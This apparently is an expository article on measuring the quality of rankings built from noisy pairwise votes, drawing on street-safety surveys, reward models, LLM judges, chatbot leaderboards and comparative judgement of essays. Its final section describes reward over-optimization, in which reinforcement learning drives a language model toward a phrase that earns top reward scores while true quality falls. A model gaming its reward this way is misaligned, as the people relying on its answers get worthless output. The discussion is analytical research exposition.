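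| Number of streets | Votes per street | Pairs in the right order | Kendall's tau | Agreement with new votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 78% | 0.57 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 92% | 0.84 | 58% |

The ranking of 1,000 streets is very good, even though it agrees with only 58% of new votes. The votes are so noisy that even a perfect ranking would agree with only 60%.

*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2007) studies the same situation mathematically. If each vote is right with probability ½ + *γ*, the most probable order is very unlikely to misplace any item by more than a multiple of (log *n*)/*γ*², where *n* is the number of items. The limit on the average misplacement does not grow with *n*. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, show that the most probable order is also close to the truth when the data are complete but noisy rankings. Both results are more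 useful as explanations than as guarantees. For example, when votes are right 60% of the time, the limit on the average misplacement is 7,000 places, which is too large to be useful for a list of 1,000 streets.

Few projects have hundreds of votes per item, and Place Pulse has about three per image for each question. A learned function can make up for some of this shortage by combining votes on similar items. Suppose 21 pairs of streets differ mainly in whether they have trees, each pair gets one vote, and 70% of people prefer the street with trees. Each vote has a 30% chance of favoring the street without trees, but the chance that most of the 21 votes do is only about 3%. A function that recognizes trees can learn from all 21 votes. However, it may misjudge a street that differs from similar-looking ones in a way it doesn't detect.

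Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that a reward model that agrees with nearly all votes must also order most pairs correctly, provided the raters seldom make mistakes. But for a model that agrees with 99% of votes, the result guarantees at best that only 60% of pairs are in the right order, and it does not apply if agreement is below 85%. Real reward models usually agree with fewer votes than that, so evidence that their rankings are good has to come from experiments.

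Some evidence suggests that a ranking of only a few items can be accurate even when many individual judgments are wrong. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) had language models judge answers to mathematics problems. The judges were often wrong on about 20% of individual cases, but they consistently ranked the models that wrote the answers in order of actual performance. Each model had answered many problems, so many of the mistakes could cancel out.

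### Mistakes that more votes do not fix

More votes don't help if the raters share a misunderstanding, as Bing's crowd workers did. If 40% of voters favor the street that is really safer, a majority of 100 votes will favor it only about 2% of the time.

*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight general-purpose reward models with experts who judged pairs of research ideas. On 50 pairs with one idea by a person and one by a language model, the reward models agreed with the experts only 8% to 41% of the time. All eight did worse than guessing, so averaging them would not have helped. On 50 pairs in which both ideas were by language models, six of the eight agreed with the experts at least 62% of the time. The reward models could order machine-written ideas moderately well but misjudged how those ideas compared with human ones, perhaps because they favored polished writing.

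Xin and colleagues' own reward models scored 98% and 100% on the mixed pairs. But the models' training data also included pairs of human and machine-written ideas, so the models may have learned to recognize human ideas rather than good ones.

A consistent mistake may barely lower the accuracy. Suppose 10% of streets have graffiti, and these are spread evenly through the true safety order. A model ranks them all as the least safe but otherwise makes no mistakes. Only 18% of pairs contain one street with graffiti and one without, and the model gets half of those wrong. Its accuracy is 91% and its tau is 0.82, but a city that used the ranking to choose where to spend money would start with the streets that have graffiti, most of which are not among the least safe.

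Language models used as judges have known biases, such as favoring longer answers or those in a particular position. According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), common remedies such as averaging scores or using a panel of judges assume that the judges are perfect or that their errors cancel out. The paper proves that combining more judges cannot remove all uncertainty about a ranking unless something is known about how good the judges are.

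It can be hard to tell from a ranking whether the errors behind it cancelled out. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five language models judged about 4,000 contests between nine systems, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. Two judges had a tau of 0.889 (2 of the 36 pairs ordered differently from the human ranking), two had 0.667 (6 pairs) and one had 0.167 (15 pairs). A majority vote of all five ordered 4 pairs differently, more than either of the two best judges. The researchers also simulated judges that disagreed just as often, but at random, and every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. This doesn't show that the judges were unbiased, because nine systems are too few to distinguish bias from chance. Checking whether a judge's mistakes repeatedly favor the same systems is more informative.

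### Why high accuracy can go with a poor ranking

Two models can get the same number of pairs right even though only one puts the best item first, which is all that matters to someone who wants to pick a winner. For example, if the true order of five items is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, one model might rank them 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 and another 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. Each gets 8 of 10 pairs right, so both have a tau of 0.6, and Spearman's rho is 0.7 for both. Only the first model ranks item 1 at the top.

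With real models, too, accuracy on pairs does not always predict how often a model finds the best item. Xin and colleagues tested models on 285 sets of four research ideas, using conference reviews as the standard. The language model DeepSeek-v4-pro and the specialized tool AutoResearchClaw ordered almost the same share of pairs correctly (55.1% and 55.2%). DeepSeek-v4-pro found the best idea in 24.9% of the sets, about as often as guessing would, and AutoResearchClaw found it in 31.3%. With 285 sets, part of that difference could be luck. In Yang and colleagues' video test, Qwen3-VL-8B ordered more pairs correctly than IXC-2.5-Reward (77.2% against 74.0%) but was no better at finding the best of four answers (47.7% against 48.7%).

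Finding the best item is harder than ordering a pair because one wrong comparison is enough to fail, as *RMGAP* (2026) points out. The best of four answers has to beat three others, so a model that was right about each comparison 77.4% of the time, with independent mistakes, would find the best answer in 0.774³ ≈ 46% of cases. Yang and colleagues' main model has that accuracy on pairs and found the best answer 50.7% of the time.

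Easy pairs can hide this weakness. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more systems of varying quality to a test of search engines can raise the correlation even if a judge can't tell the best ones apart. For example, a judge that orders ten strong systems at random has a tau of about 0. Suppose we add ten weak systems, which the judge always ranks below the strong ones but also orders at random among themselves. It then gets all 100 pairs of a strong and a weak system right, and half of the other 90. Its tau rises to 0.53, though its ordering of the strong systems is no better. Reporting tau separately for the top ten would reveal this.

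Xin and colleagues also made their test pairs easier by requiring a gap of at least half a point between the two ideas' average review scores, so their models were probably more accurate on those pairs than they would be on neighboring ideas in a full ranking.

### From pair judgments to a ranking

Unlike a scoring model, a model that takes two items at once can produce a cycle. If it predicts that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, any ranking must contradict at least one of these predictions. This can make the ranking worse if the contradicted predictions were correct.

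Finding the order that overrules the fewest judgments is computationally hard for long lists. Balcan, Bansal and colleagues prove in *Robust Reductions from Ranking to Classification* that sorting items by their number of wins has an equally good guarantee. They start with a simple case in which every item is either good or bad, and each pair ranked with the bad item above the good one counts as a mistake. Sorting by wins makes at most twice as many mistakes as the model made when comparing good items with bad ones.

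The cycle above shows how one mistake can become two. If C is the only good street, the model made one mistake, choosing B over C. Its choice of A over B doesn't count, since both are bad. But each street has one win, and if the tie is broken in the order A, B, C, the ranking puts both bad streets above the good one. Ailon and Mohri use such a cycle in *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification* to prove that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that mistakes will less than double.

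They avoid the doubling by using QuickSort, a standard sorting procedure, with random choices. It picks a random item, puts everything the model prefers to that item on one side and everything else on the other, then does the same within each side. In the example, starting with A gives C, A, B and no mistakes. Starting with B gives A, B, C and two mistakes, and starting with C gives B, C, A and one mistake. The average is one mistake, the same as the model's own. When every item is either good or bad, the average number of mistakes always equals the model's own.

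QuickSort also needs far fewer comparisons. Counting wins among 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons, while QuickSort takes about 11,000 if the model's judgments are consistent. It needs even fewer if only the top of the list matters.

Ailon and Mohri's guarantee is weaker for a full order than for two groups, because the expected number of mistakes may double. A model that gets 90% of pairs right will produce a ranking that gets at least 80% of pairs right on average. If the model gets 75% right, the guarantee falls to 50%, which is no better than shuffling the list.

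These figures refer to accuracy against the true order, on pairs drawn from the list being ranked. For noisy labels, Balcan and colleagues have a more useful result, which applies when each item is either good or bad. The ranking's error exceeds the lowest possible by at most twice the model's avoidable error. In their example, a model is wrong 25% of the time, but 20 points of that are noise that no model could predict. The avoidable error is 5 points, so the ranking's error is at most 10 points above the lowest possible. This result requires either that the model sees the whole list when it compares two items, or that the rest of the list doesn't affect which of the two is more likely to be better.

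Neither paper assumes that the model's mistakes are independent, so the guarantees cover the worst possible arrangement of mistakes. Sorting often does better in practice. In Place Pulse, for example, scores computed from the simpler network's judgments predicted votes better than the judgments themselves did. Similarly, *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo and similar ratings predicted the next game better than more complex methods did in chess, tennis, Go and other games, even though the results did not fit a Bradley-Terry model with fixed strengths. With limited data, a simple model that is slightly wrong may predict better than a flexible one with too many parameters to estimate well.

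### Choosing a measure of ranking quality

The right measure depends on which mistakes matter and what is known about the true order.

| Measure | Suitable use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy or Kendall's tau | Studies that use the whole order | Treats all wrong pairs alike |
| Spearman's rho | Studies in which large misplacements do the most harm | A few badly misplaced items can dominate |
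| Top-*k* accuracy | Picking one or a few winners | Ignores the rest of the order |
| Average precision (AP) correlation | Shortlists, when only the order is known | Needs a complete true order |
| Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) | Search results with graded relevance | Needs a grade for every item |
| Expected discounted rank correlation | Shortlists, when some preferences are unknown | Its maximum depends on which preferences are known |
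| Soft pairwise accuracy | Comparing systems that each have many test results | Needs repeated measurements of every system |

Tau and rho can't distinguish the two five-item rankings above, but measures that give more weight to the top can. Ackerman and Chen describe two such measures in *Evaluating Rank Accuracy based on Incomplete Pairwise Preferences*. One, AP correlation, calculates the share of items above each item that belong above it, starting with the second item. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. The order 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 scores 0.75, and 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 scores 0.50.

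NDCG starts with a grade for each item. An item with grade *g* in position *k* contributes

$$\frac{2^{g} - 1}{\log_2(1 + k)}$$

and the total is divided by the total for the perfect order. If items 1 to 5 have grades from 5 down to 1, the two rankings score 0.99 and 0.80. These numbers depend heavily on the grades. If the grade itself replaced 2^*g* − 1 in the formula, the second ranking would score 0.94. The scale is also easy to misread, since even the exact reverse of the true order scores 0.54 with the original formula. Pairwise votes don't supply grades, and a Bradley-Terry score is not a natural substitute because its units are arbitrary. NDCG is therefore a better fit for search engines, where people have graded each page, than for Place Pulse.

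Ackerman and Chen designed expected discounted rank correlation for cases where only some preferences are known. They rank each item by the length of the longest chain of known preferences above it. Each item gets a point for every known better item that the ranking places above it and half a point for every item whose relation to it is unknown. They give less weight to points for items lower in the true order, and rescale the total toward a range of −1 to 1.

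If we know only that item 1 beats items 2 and 3, that 2 beats 4, and that 3 beats 5, the order 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 scores 0.29 and the order 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 scores 0.06. The perfect order scores only 0.41, because each unknown pair adds at most half a point. The measure can compare rankings on the same data, but a score of 0.29 is hard to interpret by itself. The measure also doesn't allow contradictory preferences, so researchers would have to remove the cycles from noisy votes before using it.

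Another option is to weight each pair by the gap between the items' true scores. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) uses this weighted accuracy alongside tau, because confusing an excellent item with a terrible one is usually worse than swapping two neighbors. It notes that the result depends on how the scores are distributed, so it is hard to compare across datasets.

Machine translation shows how hard it is to settle on one measure. WMT, an annual research competition, tests how closely programs that grade translation systems agree with human graders. From 2007 to 2013 it used Spearman's rho, which penalizes swapping two nearly equal systems as much as swapping two very different ones. In 2014 it changed to Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves. But according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), this measure proved very sensitive to systems that were much better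 or worse than the rest. In 2021 the organizers adopted pairwise accuracy, which, like Spearman's rho, ignores the size of the differences.

In 2024 they chose soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues had designed to take account of how certain each comparison is. For every pair of systems, it uses two *p*-values, one from the human grades ($p^h$) and one from the program's grades ($p^m$). A value near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 means strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 means no evidence either way. The measure is the average over all pairs of

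$$1 - \lvert p^h - p^m \rvert$$

If the value is 0.45 from the human grades and 0.55 from the program's, the two sets of grades favor different systems, so ordinary pairwise accuracy counts an error. Soft pairwise accuracy gives 0.90 because both values indicate that the systems are almost equal. If the values are 0.01 and 0.40, ordinary accuracy gives full credit, but soft accuracy gives only 0.61 because the program's grades don't show the clear difference that the human grades do.

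Thompson and colleagues tested both measures on past competitions. In the 2022 English–German contest, 21 grading programs received only 11 different scores under ordinary accuracy, but 21 under soft accuracy. Soft accuracy also showed significant differences between 163 pairs of programs, compared with 108 for ordinary accuracy. Across six contests, soft accuracy increased the number of significant differences by 31% on average, and its results changed less when the researchers removed some of the translation systems.

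A chatbot leaderboard could use soft pairwise accuracy because each chatbot has thousands of votes. The measure is less suitable for Place Pulse, where about three votes per image are too few to show a clear difference between most pairs of streets. Most of the human *p*-values would be close to 0.5, so a model that rated every street the same would score well.

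## Would the ranking survive different votes or different raters?

Place Pulse has about three votes per image, so the positions of many streets depend partly on luck and would change in a new round of voting. Reliability is how closely a fresh set of votes of the same kind would reproduce a ranking. A good ranking has to be reliable, but that isn't enough, because voters who share a misunderstanding will produce the same wrong order every time.

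### Splitting the votes in half

Researchers can rarely collect all the votes twice, so they split the votes they have at random into two halves, fit scores to each half separately, and correlate the two sets of scores. They repeat this with many random splits and average the correlations, because a single split can give a high correlation by chance.

Each half has only half the votes, so the average correlation *r* understates the reliability of the full ranking. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the correlation that *k* times as many votes would give:

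$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If the halves correlate at 0.6, two full sets of votes should correlate at 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. The formula assumes that errors in different votes are independent.

In the study of Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues split the experts, rather than the votes, into two groups. The two groups' rankings had an average Spearman's rho of 0.836 when the experts compared paintings and 0.757 when they graded them. With five experts, each group has only two or three, and the formula gives estimates of about 0.91 and 0.86 for full panels of five.

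The researchers also checked whether the choice of pairs affected the ranking. Using proxy data for all 1,225 possible pairs in a category, they found that a ranking from 612 pairs correlated with the ranking from all of them at a rho of 0.986. That figure is inflated because the 612 pairs count toward both rankings. Still, it suggests that different experts would change the ranking more than different pairs would.

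### Redrawing votes, raters or items

The bootstrap can give a margin of error for each item's place as well as for an accuracy. Researchers repeatedly resample the votes with replacement, and each sample leaves out about 37% of the original votes. They fit new scores to each sample and record every item's place. If a street places between 4th and 9th in the middle 95% of the samples, its 95% interval is 4th to 9th.

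With 100 votes per pair for street images A, B and C, B would overtake A in about 0.2% of samples. With ten votes per pair and similar results, B would overtake A in almost 20% of samples.

What the interval means depends on what the researchers redraw.

| Redrawn at random | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Single votes | Whether more votes from the same mix of people would give the same order |
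| Raters, each with all their votes | Whether other people of the same kind would give the same order |
| Questions to chatbots, each with all its votes | Whether other questions of the same kind would give the same order |
| Items, such as streets or cities | Whether a finding about the whole list would hold for other items |

One person cast 7,168 votes in Place Pulse. If researchers redraw individual votes with replacement, each sample includes about 63% of that person's votes. If they redraw raters instead, the person is missing from 37% of the samples and counts at least twice in another 26%. A ranking that changes a lot between the samples of raters depends on one person's habits, which redrawing individual votes would hide.

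Resampling items can test averages and correlations, but not the rank of a particular street, because the street has no rank in samples that leave it out. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, compared how often language models called streets unsafe when told to answer as different kinds of people. They resampled the 56 cities 10,000 times, so their intervals include the uncertainty from the choice of cities.

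### When experts replace crowd workers

Every bootstrap sample is drawn from the same voters, so bootstrapping can't show how a different kind of rater would have voted. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so a two-person panel's verdict often depends on an arbitrary rule for settling splits. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons on which the expert panel and the crowd panel were each unanimous. The panels gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting ties, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Even so, the ranking of the six models was the same whether it was based on the experts' votes or the crowd workers' votes.

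MT-Bench, an older benchmark, made a similar comparison on a smaller scale with a different set of six models. Its authors and a group of recruited experts picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons, but the rankings again matched.

On all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for resolving split votes. The 2.5% comes from calling every split a tie, which divides the same 265 or so reversals by a larger total. Four of the five rules that Jha tried left the ranking unchanged. The fifth, which favored the answer shown as A, then ties, then B, moved four of the six models. Jha attributes this change to an imbalance in the data, where B wins 1.78 times as often as A.

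The 9.2% doesn't prove that experts and crowd workers have different standards. Suppose 82% of all raters prefer the same answer in every comparison and nobody chooses a tie. Two panels of two people drawn from this population would pick opposite winners on about 9% of the comparisons where both panels were unanimous. A useful control would be to regroup the same four raters into two panels, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and count the reversals again.

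The models' win rates are better evidence of a real difference between experts' and crowd workers' votes. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about one point.

Two neighboring models swap places when the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. Jha estimates the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbors were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha redrew the comparisons and ranked the models again from each panel's votes, the two rankings differed in 28% of the samples.

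Jha then estimated what would happen on longer leaderboards by spreading more models evenly over the same range of win rates. The last column below gives the expected agreement between the two panels' rankings under the same assumptions.

| Models | Gap between neighbors | Chance of at least one change of place | Expected Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 | 0.91 |
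| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 | 0.86 |

With twenty models, some will almost certainly change places, but most of the order stays the same. Either panel is mostly reliable for identifying roughly the top five, but not for determining whether a model is 7th or 8th.

These estimates assume that the shifts are independent between models and roughly follow a bell curve, and Jha had only six models to check this with. The formula's 28% for six models matches the result from redrawing the comparisons, mostly by coincidence, though Jha treats the match as support for the rest of the table. The 28% is for evenly spaced models. With the real gaps, four of which are below 3 points, the same formula gives about 60%. Redrawing the comparisons also keeps the same panels, while the formula is for new ones. The estimates of 0.86 and 0.9997 are therefore rougher than they look. Jha expects real leaderboards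 to do worse, because their models are more tightly packed.

The labels on individual pairs can be unreliable even when the ranking of models is stable, and reward models learn from those labels. Jha also had three language models judge MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. How often a model "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans labeled the pairs.

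### Removing the most influential votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the fewest votes one would have to remove to change the top of a leaderboard. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two (0.003%) moves GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. Removing three is enough to change which models are in the top five.

There are 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from that set, so refitting the scores for every pair is impractical. Instead, the researchers choose two models to swap and estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote, including votes on other models, counted slightly less. They remove the votes that this estimate suggests would narrow the gap most, then refit the Bradley-Terry model from scratch to see whether the order has changed. Refitting confirms each change they report, but the search can miss some. With about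 50,000 votes, the search takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

Surprising results affect a Bradley-Terry score the most. A loss that had a 5% chance moves the score 19 times as much as a win that had a 95% chance. Both of the removed votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. But removing two such losses from a model with 4,000 votes raises its score by only about 0.4 Elo points, so the top two models must have been almost level.

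The result of this test depends on how lopsided the votes are, while sampling error also shrinks as votes are added. Suppose two chatbots meet 10,000 times and A wins 52% of the votes. If the two were equally good, a lead that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, so A's lead is statistically significant. But removing 401 of A's wins, about 4% of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes and the same 52%, A's lead is far more certain, yet removing about 4% of the votes still reverses it.

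A low figure means that the result rests on a narrow margin and that a small group of unusual voters could have decided it. It does not estimate how often the ranking is wrong, because losing votes by chance would not remove exactly the 401 that matter most to the result.

| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
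| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, language-model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench held up better because it uses expert raters and 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask for whatever they like, including poems and film recommendations. The questions may well matter, but the raters can't be the whole explanation. MT-Bench was also fairly robust with a language model as judge, and basketball rankings are nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's even though they use game results instead of votes. A simpler explanation is that MT-Bench ranks only six models, so the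 top two are less likely to be close.

### How many votes an item needs

The figure of about 22 comparisons per street image comes from Gu, Quintana and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Image-based Surveys for Urban Visual Perception*. They asked 309 university students the six Place Pulse questions about street images from Lima, Amsterdam and Athens, and collected an average of 92 pairwise votes per image. They then drew two separate sets of votes with the same number per image, calculated scores from each set, and squared the correlation between the scores. They repeated this 200 times for each number of votes per image and looked for the smallest number that gave a squared correlation of 0.8.

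The number of votes needed per image depended on the question and the scoring method. It was 22 to 29 with the Q score, a simple formula based on an image's own results and those of its opponents, and 29 to 37 with TrueSkill. Grading images from 1 to 5 required only 12 to 19 grades per image, although the results varied more between questions.

The minimum of 22 votes per image is the lowest of the six estimates and comes from the question about beauty, on which scores settled fastest. Beneduce and colleagues applied it to TrueSkill scores for safety, although Gu and colleagues' results suggest that safety needs at least 29. Even with a minimum of 22, only 1,530 of the 110,988 Place Pulse images had enough safety votes.

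A squared correlation of 0.8 is a demanding standard, equivalent to a plain correlation of 0.89. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a plain correlation of 0.8 would take only 10 to 14 votes. The same formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two rounds of voting with Place Pulse's 3.35 votes per image. This estimate is rough because Place Pulse has more varied images and voters. Gu and colleagues got similar thresholds from their group's international survey of 1,000 people, but only by extending a fitted curve beyond 15 votes.

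The number of votes needed depends on how the ranking will be used. A score based on *n* votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 2/√*n*, which is 0.43 for 22 votes. Two streets whose true scores differ by half a point would come out in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Reducing this to 2.5% would take about 120 votes per street. So 22 votes can be enough for a map that shows which districts look safe, but not for deciding which of two similar streets to repair first.

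### When the choice of pairs inflates reliability

Schools and examination boards use pairwise votes too, under the name of comparative judgement. Teachers compare essays two at a time, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their votes into marks. The standard measure of reliability in this field is scale separation reliability. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) gives it as

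$$\text{SSR} = \frac{V - E}{V}$$

where *V* is the variance of the estimated scores and *E* is the average of their squared standard errors. If *V* is 2 and *E* is 0.5, the coefficient is 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the spread reflects real differences. With the same errors but more similar essays, so that *V* is 0.7, it drops to 0.29.

Earlier advice was to collect 12 to 37 comparisons per essay, based on reaching a chosen value of this coefficient. The 2022 paper recommends 41, based on simulations with randomly chosen pairs. It also warns that the coefficient can be too high when raters have different standards.

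A bigger problem arises when software chooses the pairs. Adaptive systems use the votes so far to pair essays that seem close in quality, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one wastes a teacher's time. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the coefficient, producing values above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

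In an extreme case, sixteen equally good essays meet in eight pairs, and the judges choose at random. From then on, the software pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers. However many votes follow, the only evidence about the gap between the two groups is the eight first-round votes, all of which the winners won by definition. The model therefore scores the winners much higher, and the variance of the scores is large. If the software calculates each essay's standard error from its number of votes, the errors shrink with every round, and the coefficient rises toward 1. With random pairing, winners and losers would meet again, and the gap would disappear.

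Real systems mix the essays more than this, but the tendency is the same. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) finds that this tendency also affects Swiss tournaments, where items meet opponents with similar records, and that the usual methods of pulling scores together don't correct it. The company Digital Assess made its system less adaptive in response. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which is otherwise favorable to the method, accepts that the adaptive part of the algorithm caused the problem.

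A simple safeguard is to hold out some randomly chosen pairs and check how well the scores predict the votes on them. Scores fitted to random votes would be about 50% accurate, whatever the coefficient.

### Errors that resampling cannot detect

Each bootstrap sample repeats any bias in how the votes were collected. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes several such biases on Chatbot Arena. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models are on the leaderboard. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, published a reply disputing many of the paper's claims.

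Some models appear far more often than others. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest rate for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this is better for users. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, uneven sampling would only make some scores more precise than others, and the bootstrap would measure that difference. But when voters' tastes differ, a model's score also depends on which opponents it faces. The bootstrap doesn't measure this effect, because every bootstrap sample has the same mix of opponents.

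Retired models raise a similar problem, since their votes come from comparisons with older opponents on older questions. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing without any announcement, while the official list of retired models had 47. Arena has agreed to mark retired models clearly.

Companies whose models appear more often receive more of the users' questions, which they can train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain in human votes is unknown. The objection is fair, but the experiment still makes it plausible that a high rank partly reflects training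 on the site's questions, and resampling the site's votes can't rule that out.

The sharpest dispute is over selective publication. Companies could test several private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best, and Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Bootstrapping the winner's votes doesn't correct this, because the resulting interval has the usual width and is centered on the inflated score.

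To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Both sides are right, because a company that picks the higher score is exploiting that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but the higher-scoring version may have been better, in which case choosing it is legitimate.

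The size of the effect in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide, since they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty elsewhere. Arena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which Singh and colleagues chose. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Chance alone would produce about that much, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of five or six points.

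Arena also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, this doesn't address the complaint, because the company chooses which model to release after seeing the scores.

As Arena says, the bias fades as new votes arrive after the release, but it fades slowly if the old votes still count. After 3,000 new votes, an 11-point bias would still be about 5.5 points. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, Arena now plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Calculating the published score from the new votes alone would remove this bias immediately.

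## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

When developers pick the highest-scoring of many answers, as when they pick the highest-scoring of many chatbots, noise in the scores tends to make the winner look better than it is. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes *N* answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the scores to change the language model itself. The language model writes several answers to each training question, and the algorithm makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. After many rounds, the language model writes high-scoring answers at the first attempt.

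Test votes mostly compare ordinary answers, often from other language models. But best-of-N depends on how the reward model treats the few answers it scores highest, and reinforcement learning produces answers that did not exist when people voted. Developers measure how far a language model has moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if every answer keeps its original probability. Best-of-N moves the model by log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is only 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so developers often add a penalty for moving too far.

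Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in a hundred is worthless but contains a phrase that earns the top score. Only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the reward model's accuracy is 98%. But if the user gets the highest-scoring of several answers, that answer is worthless 4% of the time when there are 4 to choose from, 15% when there are 16, and 63% when there are 100. Reinforcement learning would make the phrase more common until nearly every answer contained it. Researchers call it over-optimization when the scores keep rising while the true quality falls.

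Random errors are less harmful. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. The top-scoring answer is then partly good and partly lucky. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out numerically how much of its lead over the average answer is real. The relationship also has an exact form, where *a* is the pairwise accuracy:

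$$\text{real share of the lead} = \sin^2\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

The real share is about 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. With errors of this kind, a larger *N* still gives better answers, but the answers improve less than their scores do. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore behave very differently, depending on whether their errors are random or concentrated in answers that score too high.

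### An experiment with a known truth

Nobody has the true scores of answers to open-ended questions, so Wen and colleagues used a reward model in their place. They trained ten reward models from the same version of the language model Llama 3, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every model served in turn as the truth for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations. The researchers measured each model's accuracy against the stand-in truth on RewardBench, an older benchmark of paired good and bad answers. They then used each model for best-of-N and for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and calculated

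$$\frac{\text{true improvement when using this reward model}}{\text{true improvement when using the true scores}}$$

| Agreement between accuracy and improvement | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's result | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The last row would be 1 if the most accurate reward model always gave the best result, and 0.5 if it always gave the second best. So accuracy was a useful guide, but a developer who chose the most accurate reward model would often have missed the one that gave the best result.

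The correlations are probably higher than they would be for a typical choice between reward models. All ten models came from the same starting model and differed only in how many labels were flipped, whereas real reward models also differ in size, training data and learned flaws. Even so, Wen and colleagues saw both kinds of error. True quality hardly fell as *N* grew when the model trained on unflipped labels served as the ground truth. It eventually fell for almost every other reward model when the ground truth was a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, even for some with similar accuracy.

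The choice of test pairs also mattered. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results best on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, it predicted results best on pairs of a high-ranking answer and a middling one, presumably because PPO changes the language model more, so most of its later answers rank high.

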